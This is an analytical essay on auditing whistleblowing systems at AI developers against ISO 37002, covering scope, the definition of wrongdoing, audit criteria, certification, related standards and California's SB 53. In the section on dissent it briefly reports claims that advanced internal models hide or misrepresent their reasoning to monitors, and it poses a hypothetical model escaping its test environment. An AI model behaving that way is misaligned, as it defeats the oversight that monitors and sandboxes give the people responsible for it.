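# ISO 37002 as Audit Criteria for Whistleblowing Systems at AI Developers

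## What ISO 37002 is and how an audit would use it

ISO 37002 is an international guideline for whistleblowing management systems, which are the policies, roles, channels and procedures an organisation uses to receive, assess, address and close reports of wrongdoing. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published it in July 2021. ISO intends it for organisations of every size and sector, which includes companies that build advanced AI models.

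Suppose an auditor asks an AI developer to show that staff safety concerns reach the people who decide whether to release a model. As proof, the company offers its whistleblowing policy, a tour of its reporting portal and a log of cases, all arranged along the lines of ISO 37002. This is reasonable, since a company without such a system would struggle to show anything. But ISO 37002 gives guidance on running a system, and the auditor asked what happened to particular concerns. Much of the audit involves working out how far evidence about the system can answer that question.

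### A standard for a system

A management-system standard sets out how an organisation should plan, run, check and improve an activity, but not what the result of any one case should be. An inspector can reject a bolt if its diameter doesn't match the standard for bolts. ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021) has no similar test for the outcome of a report. Two companies could receive the same report, handle it in the same orderly way, reach opposite conclusions, and both be following the guideline.

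ISO 37002 defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, and it lets the organisation set its own whistleblowing objectives. A developer whose only objective is to acknowledge each report within a week could therefore have a fully effective system, in ISO's sense, even if no report was ever considered in a release decision. For this reason, it makes sense for an auditor to read the company's objectives before its case log.

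Management-system standards generally follow a plan-do-check-act loop. An organisation plans what it wants to achieve and how, carries out the plan, checks the results against it, acts on what it finds, and starts again. ISO 37002 uses the "harmonized structure", the clause order and common vocabulary that ISO uses across its management standards, so anyone who has audited information security or anti-bribery systems will recognise the layout. Clauses 1 to 3 contain the scope, references and definitions, and clauses 4 to 10 contain the guidance.

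| Clause | Subject | Place in the cycle | What an auditor might look at in an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context and scope | Groundwork for the plan | Whether the system covers contractors, and the teams that test and release models |
| 5 | Leadership | Supports every stage | The policy, and the duties of the board, the executives and the people who run the system |
| 6 | Planning | Plan | Risks, and the objectives the company has set itself |
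| 7 | Support | Do | Staffing, training, records, confidentiality |
| 8 | Operation | Do | Case files |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Check | Indicators, internal audit reports, minutes of management reviews |
| 10 | Improvement | Act | What the company changed after something went wrong |

Clause 8 is the longest, taking up about eight of the roughly 25 pages of guidance in the final draft that ISO put to a vote in 2021. The guidance on internal audit takes up less than a page of that draft.

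An auditor should check the system's scope early because it affects who counts as top management. ISO uses "governing body" for those with ultimate accountability, usually the board, and "top management" for those who direct and control the organisation at the highest level, usually the chief executive and senior executives. If the system covers only part of an organisation, top management means the people who run that part. A developer that confined its system to one subsidiary could therefore truthfully report that top management sees every serious case, even if the executives who approve releases work at the parent company and see none.

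Clause 8 sets out four steps for handling a report: receiving it, assessing it, addressing it, and concluding the case. The whistleblowing management function, ISO's term for the person or people with responsibility and authority for running the system, takes each report through these steps. Assessment begins with triage, which means categorising and prioritising the report and deciding where it goes next. Addressing a report means both dealing with the reported problem and protecting the people involved, with four subclauses on protection and one on the problem.

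Three principles apply across all of this. Trust means people have good reason to expect the organisation to take a report seriously and see it through. Impartiality means nobody with a stake in the outcome steers how the organisation handles the report. Protection means the organisation guards people from harm connected with a report. Vandekerckhove stressed in *ISO 37002*, an interview with the compliance-software vendor GAN Integrity, that this includes the person accused. ISO defines thirty terms in clause 3 but none of these three, so an auditor has to work out a test for each.

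### Where the text came from and where it stands

Wim Vandekerckhove, a professor of business ethics at EDHEC Business School in France, led the working group that wrote ISO 37002. The group was part of ISO's technical committee 309, which covers the governance of organisations, and BSI, the British national standards body, ran the secretariat. Drafting took three years. *Whistleblowing Management Systems and Speak-Up Cultures* (Vandekerckhove, 2026) reports that more than 160 experts from 35 countries and seven liaison bodies took part, including compliance professionals, regulators, trade unionists, campaigners and whistleblowers.

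The group compared existing Australian, Japanese, British, Canadian and French standards in a gap analysis, which looks for what each text leaves out. Vandekerckhove told GAN Integrity that the five did not contradict one another, but that each had its own emphasis and all had a lot of gaps. The group took the useful parts of each and built on them. Vandekerckhove describes the result as a consensus about good practice. Consensus among so many practitioners is a decent reason to think the guidance sensible, but it is weaker evidence that following the guidance changes what happens to reports. Establishing that would require data.

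National bodies voted on a draft for comment, ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2020), between June and August 2020. They voted on the final draft between 26 April and 21 June 2021. Parts of both drafts still circulate online, so an auditor should check that criteria come from the published standard. The scope in the 2020 draft described an "effective, responsive" system, while the published text has only "effective", and the draft's contents list has no separate heading for top management's commitment. Australia later adopted the published standard as Standards Australia's *AS ISO 37002:2023* (2023).

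ISO reviews its standards about every five years to decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw them. ISO confirmed ISO 37002 on 30 July 2026, so the July 2021 text remains in force.

There is little sign that anyone has since begun a new edition or a version written as requirements. None of the working groups that ISO listed under committee 309 in mid-2026 dealt with whistleblowing; their subjects included internal investigations, fraud controls and conflicts of interest. ISO's August list of new work (ISO, 2026) had no whistleblowing standard among the proposals then at ballot or just past it. The most closely related projects in progress are a proposal on the competence of investigators and draft requirements for bodies that audit and certify compliance management systems. Both are listed in BSI's *G/1*, the page of the British committee that shadows committee 309. Committee 309 had another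 meeting scheduled for 5 November 2026 and could have opened new work there, so anyone setting audit criteria now should check ISO's catalogue first.

ISO lets anyone read clauses 1 to 3 for free and sells the rest. The fullest freely available account of what clauses 4 to 10 recommend is Vandekerckhove's book, which gives the relevant clause numbers for each topic. The book combines ISO 37002 with the European Union's Whistleblowing Directive and the guidelines of the International Chamber of Commerce, so a given sentence may rest on any of the three. The best-known deadlines, seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, come from the Directive, so an auditor could not cite ISO 37002 to mark a company down for missing them.

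### What an audit is

ISO defines an audit as a systematic and independent process for obtaining evidence and judging objectively how far the audit criteria are met. Audit criteria are the statements against which the auditor compares the evidence, which can be a record, an interview or something the auditor observes. The auditor finds conformity if the evidence shows that the company meets a requirement, and nonconformity if it shows that the company does not. A nonconformity should lead to corrective action, which in ISO's vocabulary means removing the cause so that the failure does not recur, rather than fixing only the single case.

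One criterion, drawn from Vandekerckhove, is that the company registers every report. The auditor cannot check this from the log alone, because the log omits any report that was never entered. The auditor needs a second source, such as the inboxes of managers who receive concerns, or interviews with staff who remember raising one. If five of twenty concerns from those sources are missing from the log, the company has a nonconformity, and it is then useful to find out why those five were not recorded.

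ISO 37002 is guidance, and a company cannot be certified against it, as the hotline provider Safecall's *ISO 37002 Whistleblowing Standards* explains. The auditor and the company must therefore turn its recommendations into requirements themselves before the audit can start.

It also matters who the auditor works for. In an internal (first-party) audit, the company examines itself. A customer (second-party) audit comes from someone with an interest in the company, such as a bank or a government department that buys access to its models. An independent (third-party) audit comes from a body with no stake on either side. ISO counts an audit as internal even when an outside firm carries it out on the company's behalf, so a developer that pays a law firm to review its whistleblowing system and then publishes a favourable summary has published a summary of an internal audit. The findings may still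 be right, but outsiders should ask who chose the scope and criteria, and who decided what went into the summary.

### Recorded, delivered, considered

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer discovers on a Monday that a test for dangerous capabilities used a weaker version of the model than the one due for release on Friday. The engineer thinks the passing result is therefore worth very little, and reports this through the whistleblowing portal. This is a technical safety disagreement, meaning a staff member's reasoned view that a model, test, safeguard or release decision is less safe than the company is treating it as. It is a separate question whether this also counts as a report of wrongdoing, which ISO defines broadly as "action(s) or omission(s) that can cause harm". The company might later be able to prove any of three things about the disagreement.

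The concern is *recorded* if it is in a log. By Monday evening the portal has given it a number and a date.

A concern is *delivered* if its substance reaches the person with authority to change the disputed decision in time for them to act on it. Here, the executive who signs off the release would have to learn that the test covered the wrong version of the model. A line in a quarterly digest reading "one product-quality concern, under review" would not count, because nobody could act on it, and a full memo that arrived the following Monday would be too late. The concern can be passed on without the engineer's name, but in a team of four the content of a report can still identify its author. Confidentiality is then a genuine reason to pass on less.

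The concern is *considered* if the decision-maker gave a reasoned answer to it. The executive might postpone the release, or might go ahead and explain that the two versions differ only in ways that do not affect the test. The engineer may think that explanation is poor, and may be right, but the concern has still been considered because the answer addresses it and somebody else can examine that answer.

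Measured against these levels, the guidance is strongest on the log. According to Vandekerckhove, the company must be able to register every report and document each follow-up decision, and the whistleblowing management function has direct and unrestricted access to top management and the board. That access is valuable, but an auditor who confirms that the head of the function may telephone the chief executive still does not know whether anyone made the call before Friday. The chief executive may also be the wrong person to call, since a developer may leave release decisions to a committee or a product head. None of ISO's thirty defined terms refers to the person who owns the decision that a report is about.

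It is also easy to read too much into feedback to the reporter. Vandekerckhove recommends giving it at each step, and it is good evidence that somebody is handling the case. But it usually comes from the people who run the whistleblowing system, and they can send the engineer a courteous and accurate message before the executive has heard of the problem. They can also refer a report to another procedure, note the referral and close the file. The file is then complete, but the company has proved only that it recorded the concern.

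This kind of gap seems to be a common reason people take their concerns elsewhere. Vandekerckhove told GAN Integrity that only around 8% of whistleblowers go outside their organisation immediately. The rest of those who go outside have first tried to raise the matter internally more than once, and often the organisation neglected them rather than retaliated against them. The interview includes no source for the figure and does not cover AI companies specifically, so it is best read as an experienced observer's summary.

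All three terms describe what a company can prove, which may be less than what happened. The engineer might have spoken to the executive in a corridor, and the executive might have thought hard about it and decided to go ahead, without either of them writing anything down. An auditor who finds no trace of that conversation can report that the company has not shown delivery, but would need different evidence, starting with an interview, to report that the executive never knew.

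## Whether a technical safety disagreement counts as a report of wrongdoing

An engineer who sends a message saying that a safety test used the wrong version of a model has not accused anyone of wrongdoing. Whoever ran the test may have made an honest mistake, or may think the two versions are similar enough. An auditor still has to decide whether the message is a report of wrongdoing, because the answer determines which records to ask for and whether a company that ignored the message departed from ISO 37002.

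The answer also affects whether the engineer is protected. ISO defines detrimental conduct as harm connected with whistleblowing, and its examples include poor performance ratings, a change of duties and isolation. If the message is only an ordinary technical comment, a manager who marks the engineer down for it may be managing badly but not going against the guidance on protection. But ISO also extends protection to "prospective or perceived whistleblowers", which would help an engineer whose manager treats the message as an accusation.

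### What the definitions cover

Clause 3.8 of ISO 37002 defines wrongdoing as acts or omissions that can cause harm, and three notes expand on this definition. The first gives an open-ended list of examples, including breaches of rules or of the organisation's own policies, and bad behaviour such as bullying, gross negligence or abuse of authority. The list also includes acts or omissions that create a risk of harm to public health and safety or to the public interest, which don't require anyone to have broken a rule or behaved badly. Under the second note, the wrongdoing or the harm can be in the future. Under the third, the potential harm can come from one event or a series of them.

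Taken literally, the definition of wrongdoing covers far too much. Releasing any capable AI model can cause harm, and so can holding back a model that would have helped doctors. The definition sets no minimum likelihood or severity of harm. ISO introduces those factors only at triage, after the report has arrived.

Clause 3.9 also requires the reporter to have a reasonable belief that the information is true at the time of reporting. The belief must rest on the person's own observation, experience or information, and be one "which would also be held by a person in the same circumstances". ISO's 2020 draft required only "reasonable grounds to believe", so the comparison with another person was added later.

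The reporter must reasonably believe that the information is true, but doesn't need a view on whether it amounts to wrongdoing. Our engineer, for example, must reasonably believe that the test used the weaker model. Clause 3.9 does not specify who the "person in the same circumstances" is. For a technical concern, a colleague with similar training and access is a sensible choice, since hardly anyone else could assess it.

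### Four cases

Suppose a developer releases a model without running a test that its safety framework requires. A safety framework is a developer's own policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs as its capabilities grow. Skipping the test fits ISO 37002's definition of wrongdoing because it breaches the organisation's policy and can cause harm. ISO defines a policy as intentions and direction formally expressed by top management, so a framework that executives adopted qualifies, while a testing team's private checklist might not. ISO's definition doesn't require the breach to be deliberate, although OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) counts breaches of the company's AI policies as misconduct only if they are intentional.

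This gets harder if the framework is vague. If it calls for "sufficient" safeguards, the engineer and the company may disagree about whether a breach took place. American case law on federal employees settles nothing about ISO 37002, but judges have had to draw this line in real disputes. In *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), the Federal Circuit noted that an employee can reasonably believe that someone broke a law even if the breach is debatable. The same reasoning works for a safety framework, so an auditor should accept a report of a debatable breach as a report of wrongdoing.

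Withholding a test result from the board usually also falls within the definition of wrongdoing. It is an omission that can put the public at risk if the board is about to approve a release. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2022), which based its definitions on ISO's, explicitly includes concealment. The case is more debatable if an executive condensed fifty results into one page and left out an ambiguous one, because every summary leaves something out. An auditor would then ask whether anyone had a duty to pass the result on and whether it could have changed the decision.

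Engineers rarely see board papers, which makes reporting difficult. ISO 37002 covers reports of suspected wrongdoing, so an engineer has sufficient grounds for a report after reading the board's summary and finding the result missing, but not if they only assume that boards never hear bad news.

It is arguable whether a dispute over the thoroughness of a capability test counts as a report of wrongdoing. A researcher might think that a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons gave it too few attempts and no software tools, making it look weaker than it is, while the colleague who designed the test disagrees. The researcher's factual claims easily pass the reasonable-belief test, since anyone can look up how many attempts the model had. But competent people differ on whether those facts make the result unreliable. Failing to test further is an omission that can cause harm, but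 further testing is always possible.

The Federal Circuit has considered whether a policy disagreement can count as a report of wrongdoing in two cases, with different results. John White, a civilian education specialist at an Air Force base, criticised new quality standards for colleges that taught there, and knew of complaints from thirteen of the fifty or more colleges involved. The court held that a difference of opinion over a lawful policy is not "gross mismanagement" unless the error is beyond reasonable debate, and that others sharing the employee's view is not enough. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the chief of the US Park Police had spoken to a reporter and a congressional staffer about the effects of a tight budget on her force. The board that first heard her case treated this as a policy disagreement. The court sent the case back because a policy disagreement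 can also disclose a danger to public safety.

The court quoted a Senate report to show which complaints the law protects. It does not protect an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency is not doing enough for the environment, but it does protect a nuclear engineer who says that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate. The court considers how likely the harm is, how soon it might come and how bad it would be. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees § 2302* also leaves communications about lawful policy decisions unprotected, with an exception based on the employee's reasonable belief.

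An auditor can reasonably treat a dispute about testing as a report if the person names the act or omission, the harm, and how one leads to the other. "The testing was not good enough" resembles the first employee's complaint, while "The test gave the model no tools, customers will have those tools from Friday, and nobody knows what the model can do with them" resembles the nuclear engineer's. The engineer with the wrong model version also meets this standard. However, the auditor should not follow the Federal Circuit in excluding dangers that might only arise in the future, because ISO expressly includes future harm.

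A general belief that the next model should not be trained does not by itself count as a report of wrongdoing. Training fits the literal wording of clause 3.8 because it is an act that might cause harm. But a report also needs information that could be true or false, and "we should not train this" is a judgement about what to do. The person would be reporting wrongdoing if they added a finding, for instance that the last model got out of its test environment and that the company plans to use the same environment again.

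### Dissent without a report

Some dissent never becomes a report because everyone already knows about it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article published in November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many staff no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees told Axios that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are.

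The executives have heard the argument in outline. OpenAI's chief executive publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. In reply to Axios, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that it had delayed one recent model's pre-training, the first main stage of training, to improve security.

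This dissent took the form of workplace debate, public posts and conversations with a journalist. A company in this position could accurately log no cases while hundreds of its staff were worried, so an empty log doesn't show that staff are content. Executives' general awareness of the concern also doesn't mean that a report reached them, since a chief executive can know that researchers are anxious without knowing about a particular failed test.

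Most of what Mills reports resembles the general belief about the next model, but one part could support a report of wrongdoing. Sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to monitors. Wrongdoing requires an act or omission, and this claim is only about the models. But if a company prepared to release such a model while relying on monitors that read its reasoning, a researcher would be reporting an act, a risk to the public and information that others could check.

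### How widely to read the definition

The text of ISO 37002 permits a wide reading of "wrongdoing" but does not require it. The best textual argument for the wide reading is that clause 3.8 defines wrongdoing by harm rather than fault. The drafting history gives this some support. The 2020 draft defined an investigation as finding out whether wrongdoing "has occurred", and the published standard adds wrongdoing that is occurring or is likely to occur, so an investigation can examine a planned release as well as assign blame for a past one. The draft also began its examples with "unethical behavior", which the final text drops, but this proves little because the list is open-ended. Most of the remaining examples involve fault, as does the ordinary meaning of "wrongdoing", which supports a narrower reading.

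A more practical argument is that reporters should not have to classify their own reports. Vandekerckhove advises organisations not to divide their channels by type of wrongdoing, and not to discard a report because it came through the wrong one. This seems right, because the engineer cannot know on Monday whether the wrong model version was a slip, a breach of the framework or a deliberate trick. But the argument only shows that the company should accept the report, not that it should handle it as an allegation, because the company can redirect it to another procedure at triage.

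White's case shows how a narrow reading can leave an employee unprotected. The Air Force moved White to an administrative job, on the same pay, because it had "lost confidence" in his ability to support the standards. In 1995 an Air Force report found that the standards' benefits were insignificant compared with their workload and cost, and the programme had ended by 1996. The Federal Circuit still ruled against White, because the later abandonment of the policy did not prove that its faults had been beyond debate in 1992. A court may have good reasons to limit which personnel decisions it will overturn, but a company has less reason to be so strict when deciding whom to protect from its own managers.

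The main worry about a wide reading is that it turns a colleague into a suspect. ICC says that the person reported should normally learn what the report is about, and it preserves their presumption of innocence and right of defence. These protections suit an accusation of fraud, but they are out of place in a discussion about how many attempts a model should get. ISO lets organisations use a milder term, such as "raise a concern". That softens the tone, but any investigation that follows still aims to establish whether there was wrongdoing.

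People may also keep quiet if speaking up means accusing a colleague, but the evidence for this is indirect. ICC observes that staff often see the formal channel as a last resort when they feel unable to go to their manager. In *New standards on employers*, Nowers (2022) wrote that most staff raise risks with their line managers. The article was written for the Whistleblowing International Network, which took part in drafting ISO 37002. Neither source shows that the word "wrongdoing" leads staff to raise fewer technical concerns. A narrow scope could also deter people who are unsure whether their concern qualifies. Nowers calls ISO's scope "commendably broad" and warns against protecting only those who use designated channels.

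Confidentiality is a bigger problem than either of these. Under ICC's guidelines, a manager who receives a report outside the designated channels must forward it unaltered and not disclose its content. If every objection to a test counted as a report, a manager who heard one in a meeting could not discuss it with the people best placed to answer it. ICC therefore tells companies to explain the difference between a report and an issue that management should fix in the normal course of business.

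An investigation can also leave the technical concern unresolved. Suppose an investigator finds that the colleague who designed the biological weapons test acted honestly and followed the usual method. The investigator then closes the case with a finding of "no wrongdoing", even though the test may still be inadequate.

These objections are about how a company handles a report after it arrives, while the arguments for a wide reading are mostly about accepting the report and protecting the person who sent it. A company can address both by registering the engineer's message, protecting the engineer, and having someone with the right expertise answer the technical question. It needs to investigate conduct only if there is a sign that somebody hid or ignored the problem.

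### Choosing a scope

Clause 4.3 lets an organisation determine the scope of its system, so a company can choose a narrow one. Vandekerckhove recommends a scope at least as wide as any breach of the organisation's policies or code of conduct. Of the 125 organisations that answered a question about scope in Vandekerckhove's online self-assessment tool, 15.2% accepted only reports of legal breaches and 29.6% accepted breaches of their code. The rest went further, with 34.4% accepting any concern except personal matters and 20.8% accepting any concern at all. The respondents chose to take part and nobody checked their answers, so the figures show that wide scopes exist, but not how common they are.

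The auditor has a choice as well, and does not have to copy the company's.

| Scope of the audit | What it takes in | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of law and company policy | A breached framework, and a withheld result if a rule required someone to pass it on | Test disputes, and any danger that no rule covers |
| Breaches, plus specific risks of harm | Also test disputes in which the reporter can name the act and the harm | General dissent, and worries that the reporter cannot yet make specific |
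| Every safety concern sent to the whistleblowing channel | All four cases, if staff use the channel | Disagreements in meetings, documents and chats |
| The whistleblowing channel and the company's procedures for technical dissent | All four cases, wherever staff raise them formally | Informal disagreement, and any ISO 37002 criteria for the dissent procedures |

An audit limited to breaches is easier to carry out, but it rewards a company for promising little, since a vague framework is hard to breach. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) took this approach to AI safety and listed only violations of law, regulation or company policy.

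If the auditor includes specific risks of harm in the scope, someone at the company has to decide which risks are specific enough. The auditor should therefore read a sample of the concerns the company rejected as well as those it accepted. This scope is probably the best one for an audit against ISO 37002 alone, because it follows clause 3.8 without treating every release as wrongdoing.

A developer can also legitimately include every concern sent to the channel in the system's scope, and ICC invites companies to consider opening their channels to general risks to health, safety or the environment. But ICC also warns that whistleblowing systems are generally unsuitable for emergencies, and a concern raised on Monday about a release on Friday is close to an emergency.

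To find out whether safety disagreements reach decision-makers, an auditor needs the widest scope, which includes technical dissent procedures like those at nuclear and space agencies. The criteria for those procedures have to come from a source other than ISO 37002, and the auditor should state this in the report. The auditor should also check what happens when a concern moves between the whistleblowing system and the dissent procedure, because an engineer could lose whistleblower protection once the company reclassifies the report as a technical disagreement.

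## Writing pass-or-fail criteria from a guideline

After settling the scope, the auditor writes criteria that the company can fail. ISO 37002 does not supply any. The training and certification company PECB notes in *ISO 37002:2021 Whistleblowing management systems* that clauses 4 to 10 use "should". ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission reserve "shall" for requirements, and their shared drafting rules use "should" for a course of action that is "preferred but not necessarily required" (ISO/IEC, 2004). A developer that gives its whistleblowing function no access to the board has therefore ignored ISO's advice but has not breached a requirement.

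A written criterion avoids disputes over what counts as a requirement. ISO defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory", and common practice is enough to imply one. An auditor might argue that every serious company keeps a register of reports, so a company without one has failed an implied requirement. That argument may work for the basics, but it is much harder to show what AI developers customarily do about board access, because there are few of them and most of the relevant documents are internal.

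### What a certificate is worth

ISO's *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* explains that Type A management-system standards contain requirements and Type B standards do not. A certifier can only certify a company against a document that contains requirements. Most Type B standards explain how to apply a Type A standard, so a company can seek certification against that Type A standard instead. ISO names ISO 37002 as a Type B standard that stands alone, meaning it does not accompany a Type A standard. If a company presents an accredited ISO 37002 certificate, meaning one from a certifier that a recognised body has vetted, the auditor should ask which document contained the requirements used for the certification.

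Some firms sell certificates anyway. Speeki, a compliance company, offers "independent certification" against the guideline in *ISO 37002 whistleblowing*, without mentioning accreditation. Successful clients receive a "certificate of conformity to the ISO 37002 guidelines", and Speeki treats the certification as valid for three years, with follow-up audits during that time. Yet Speeki reminds readers in *Understanding ISO Whistleblowing Guidelines* that "guidelines are not certifiable".

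Such a certificate still has some value. Speeki's auditors read policies and closed cases, interview case handlers and investigators, and may test the reporting channels. The company estimates two to three audit days for a simple single-site organisation and five to eight or more for a multinational. Its list of typical interviewees omits people who have made reports and the executives who approve products. Clients have up to three months to fix minor nonconformities and six months to fix major ones before they get the certificate, so the certificate alone does not show how many problems the auditors found.

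A certifier could do this more transparently by writing its own requirements, based on ISO 37002, and certifying companies against those. The certificate should name the requirements document, and anyone relying on the certificate should be able to read that document. A company can also audit itself and declare the result, which the current edition of ISO 19011, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), allows for. The company should disclose the requirements it used in the same way, and readers should be more sceptical of a self-declaration than of a certificate.

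### Making the guidance binding

Under ISO 19011, audit criteria can come from a company's own policies, contracts, the law or industry standards, so an auditor has several ways to turn a guideline's "should" into a binding requirement.

The simplest way to get pass-or-fail criteria from the guideline is for the company to adopt it. Its executives could resolve to follow clauses 4 to 10 and list any exceptions, with a reason for each. The company then has little ground to complain about the criteria, because it chose them. The wording of each commitment still matters. In its 2026 policy, OpenAI "aims" to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, but says it "will" give an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. An auditor can therefore fail the company for a late update, but can only record a late acknowledgement as a missed target. The auditor should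 also use the version of the policy that was in force when the report came in, since a company can rewrite its policy before an audit.

A customer can put the criteria into a contract. For example, a government department buying access to a model could require the developer to follow named recommendations and let the department's auditors check that it does. Speeki lists customer tender requirements among the reasons to seek certification, which suggests some buyers already ask for something similar. A customer needs enough leverage to impose such a requirement, and can waive it if it needs the model badly.

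Legislators and regulators can impose duties whether or not the company agrees, although these usually cover less than ISO 37002 does.

If none of these is available, the auditor can write criteria independently. The auditor should then report that the company does not meet criterion 4 of this audit, rather than that it does not conform to ISO 37002. One risk is that the auditor will adjust the criteria after seeing the evidence, perhaps under pressure from the company paying for the audit. Another is that two auditors will turn the same "should" into different criteria and disagree about the same company, although according to ISO, the principles of auditing should enable auditors working separately to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. Fixing the criteria in advance and publishing them with the findings helps with both problems. An auditor can also borrow from existing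 work, such as the self-assessment framework that Transparency International's *A framework for optimal whistleblower protection* introduces.

### Converting one recommendation

ISO 37002 recommends that the whistleblowing management function have access to top management and the board. Vandekerckhove applies this at both local and group level, which matters for a developer with several subsidiaries. The book's guidance on governance cites a group of clauses, including 5.3.2, which covers the function itself. The part about the board could be converted into a pass-or-fail criterion as follows.

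| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | The function has direct and unrestricted access to the board |
| Criterion | The head of the function can contact any director, and put an item on the board's agenda, without permission from anyone in management |
| Evidence | The function's written mandate; board agendas and minutes from the past twelve months; separate interviews with the head of the function and a non-executive director; a request for board time made during the audit |
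| Threshold | The mandate states the right; the request succeeds without a manager's approval; the head met directors without executives present at least twice in the year; nobody in management blocked, delayed or rewrote a message |
| Minor nonconformity | Access works in practice, but the mandate omits it or only one of the two meetings took place |
| Major nonconformity | The head needs a manager's permission, or a manager blocked, delayed or rewrote a message |

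The criterion replaces "unrestricted" with a specific restriction the auditor can look for. The requirement of two meetings a year is the auditor's own choice, and a small developer might reasonably argue for a different number. The live request is useful because an unused right leaves no records. A year without contact might mean that no report was serious enough to need it, or that the head of the function had learned not to ask.

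ISO 37002 defines nonconformity but not "minor" or "major", so the auditor has to define those terms too. Certifiers commonly call a nonconformity major if it casts doubt on whether the system can achieve its intended results. The introduction to ISO 37002 lists these results, including that the organisation deals with reports "in a proper and timely manner". Letting a manager stop a message to the board would be a major nonconformity because it threatens that result, while a sentence missing from the mandate would be minor.

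A harder case is a company whose general counsel reads every message before it goes to the board. The company meets the criterion if the counsel can add comments but has to pass on the original the same day. If the counsel can hold a message until it is "ready", this is a major nonconformity, even if the counsel has never done so, because the head of the function needs the counsel's permission to reach the board.

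In Vandekerckhove's self-assessment data, organisations that reported direct board access also tended to report a well-resourced function with a strong mandate. Access was not significantly associated with the organisation's size. Nobody checked the answers, but they give the auditor a reason to examine access, resources and mandate together, and little reason to excuse a developer because it is small.

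The criterion in the table covers only access, so the auditor needs another one for the messages actually sent, such as "The function tells a director within one working day about any report of serious public danger from a release due within 30 days." This criterion goes beyond the recommendation on access, so the auditor should label it as an addition and agree on it with the company beforehand.

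A percentage is a poor threshold for this second criterion. If the function forwarded eleven of last year's twelve qualifying reports on time, its success rate would be 92%, but the twelfth might be the engineer's warning that a safety test used the wrong model. A sensible rule is that a late message is a minor failure if the board still had time to act, and a major one if the release went ahead first.

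### Binding texts to pair with ISO 37002

The introduction to ISO 37002 says organisations can use it to address whistleblowing requirements in other ISO management system standards. The other standard then provides the obligation, and ISO 37002 provides the detail. ISO classes its standards on anti-bribery, compliance and AI management as Type A, so a company can fail an audit against any of them.

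ISO 37001, the anti-bribery standard, is the least useful for safety concerns. The contents list in ISO's proof of the 2025 edition includes clause 8.9, "Raising concerns". GIACC's *Module 10*, a training module from an anti-corruption centre, summarises ISO 37001's requirements on reporting: a procedure for reporting suspected bribery or breaches of the anti-bribery system, protection of the reporter's identity, and a ban on retaliation. The engineer's message concerns neither bribery nor a breach of that system, so a developer could handle every bribery report properly and still lose safety concerns like this one.

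ISO 37301, the compliance standard, is a better fit. Its clause on raising concerns covers breaches of the company's compliance policy or obligations, which include voluntary commitments. A developer that treats its safety framework as such a commitment must therefore accept reports that somebody skipped a test. It is less clear that it must accept a complaint that a test was too weak if the framework did not specify how strong the test should be. According to DNV's *Revision of ISO 37001*, ISO harmonised the 2025 anti-bribery text with ISO 37301, so a company following both should be able to run one reporting procedure.

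ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, comes closest to covering the engineer's concern. One control in its annex is a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role with respect to an AI system, at any point in the system's life. The concern need not involve a breach or misconduct. But companies can exclude annex controls if they justify doing so, and they record their choices in a "statement of applicability", which an auditor should read before relying on a certificate. The control also doesn't specify who must answer a concern or how quickly, and the ISO 37002 criteria are useful for checking this.

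The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer that signs its safety and security chapter makes a commitment that an auditor can check. Under Measure 8.3, signatories commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. Examples include staff feeling comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use and that lead to appropriate action. These examples come closer to testing results than most management standards do. However, they are indicators rather than separate duties, so a poor survey result is evidence of a weak risk culture but not automatically a failure.

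Auditors should take their criteria from the original texts. For instance, GIACC's summary says that anonymous reporting "should be permitted", but a reader cannot tell from this whether the standard requires or recommends it.

### California's SB 53

On 29 September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which regulates developers of the most advanced AI models (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Its whistleblowing rules are in section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, and FindLaw gives the text as of 1 January 2026.

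According to its summary, California Legislature's *SB 53* bans retaliation by any "frontier developer" but requires only a "large frontier developer" to run an internal reporting channel. As enacted, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It is large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

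SB 53 gives its fullest protection to "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who tests for dangerous capabilities is probably a covered employee. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that other employees are protected when they report violations of SB 53's requirements, and that the law applies only to people with employment contracts under California law. The legislature removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. A contractor who runs the same tests as the engineer is therefore not covered, although ISO 37002 explicitly includes contractors among possible whistleblowers.

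Under SB 53, the channel must be a "reasonable internal process" that lets covered employees report anonymously. They need a good-faith belief that the company's activities present a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The first ground is much harder to meet than ISO's "can cause harm". The second may be easier. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and implement a safety framework, so a report that the company skipped a test in its framework could qualify.

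An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but the ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe". The ban also covers internal reports only if they go to someone with authority over the employee, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. A compliance officer who runs the reporting portal might be neither. Other laws may fill this gap, but an auditor can avoid the question with a criterion drawn from ISO 37002 that requires the company to protect everyone who uses the channel with a reasonable belief.

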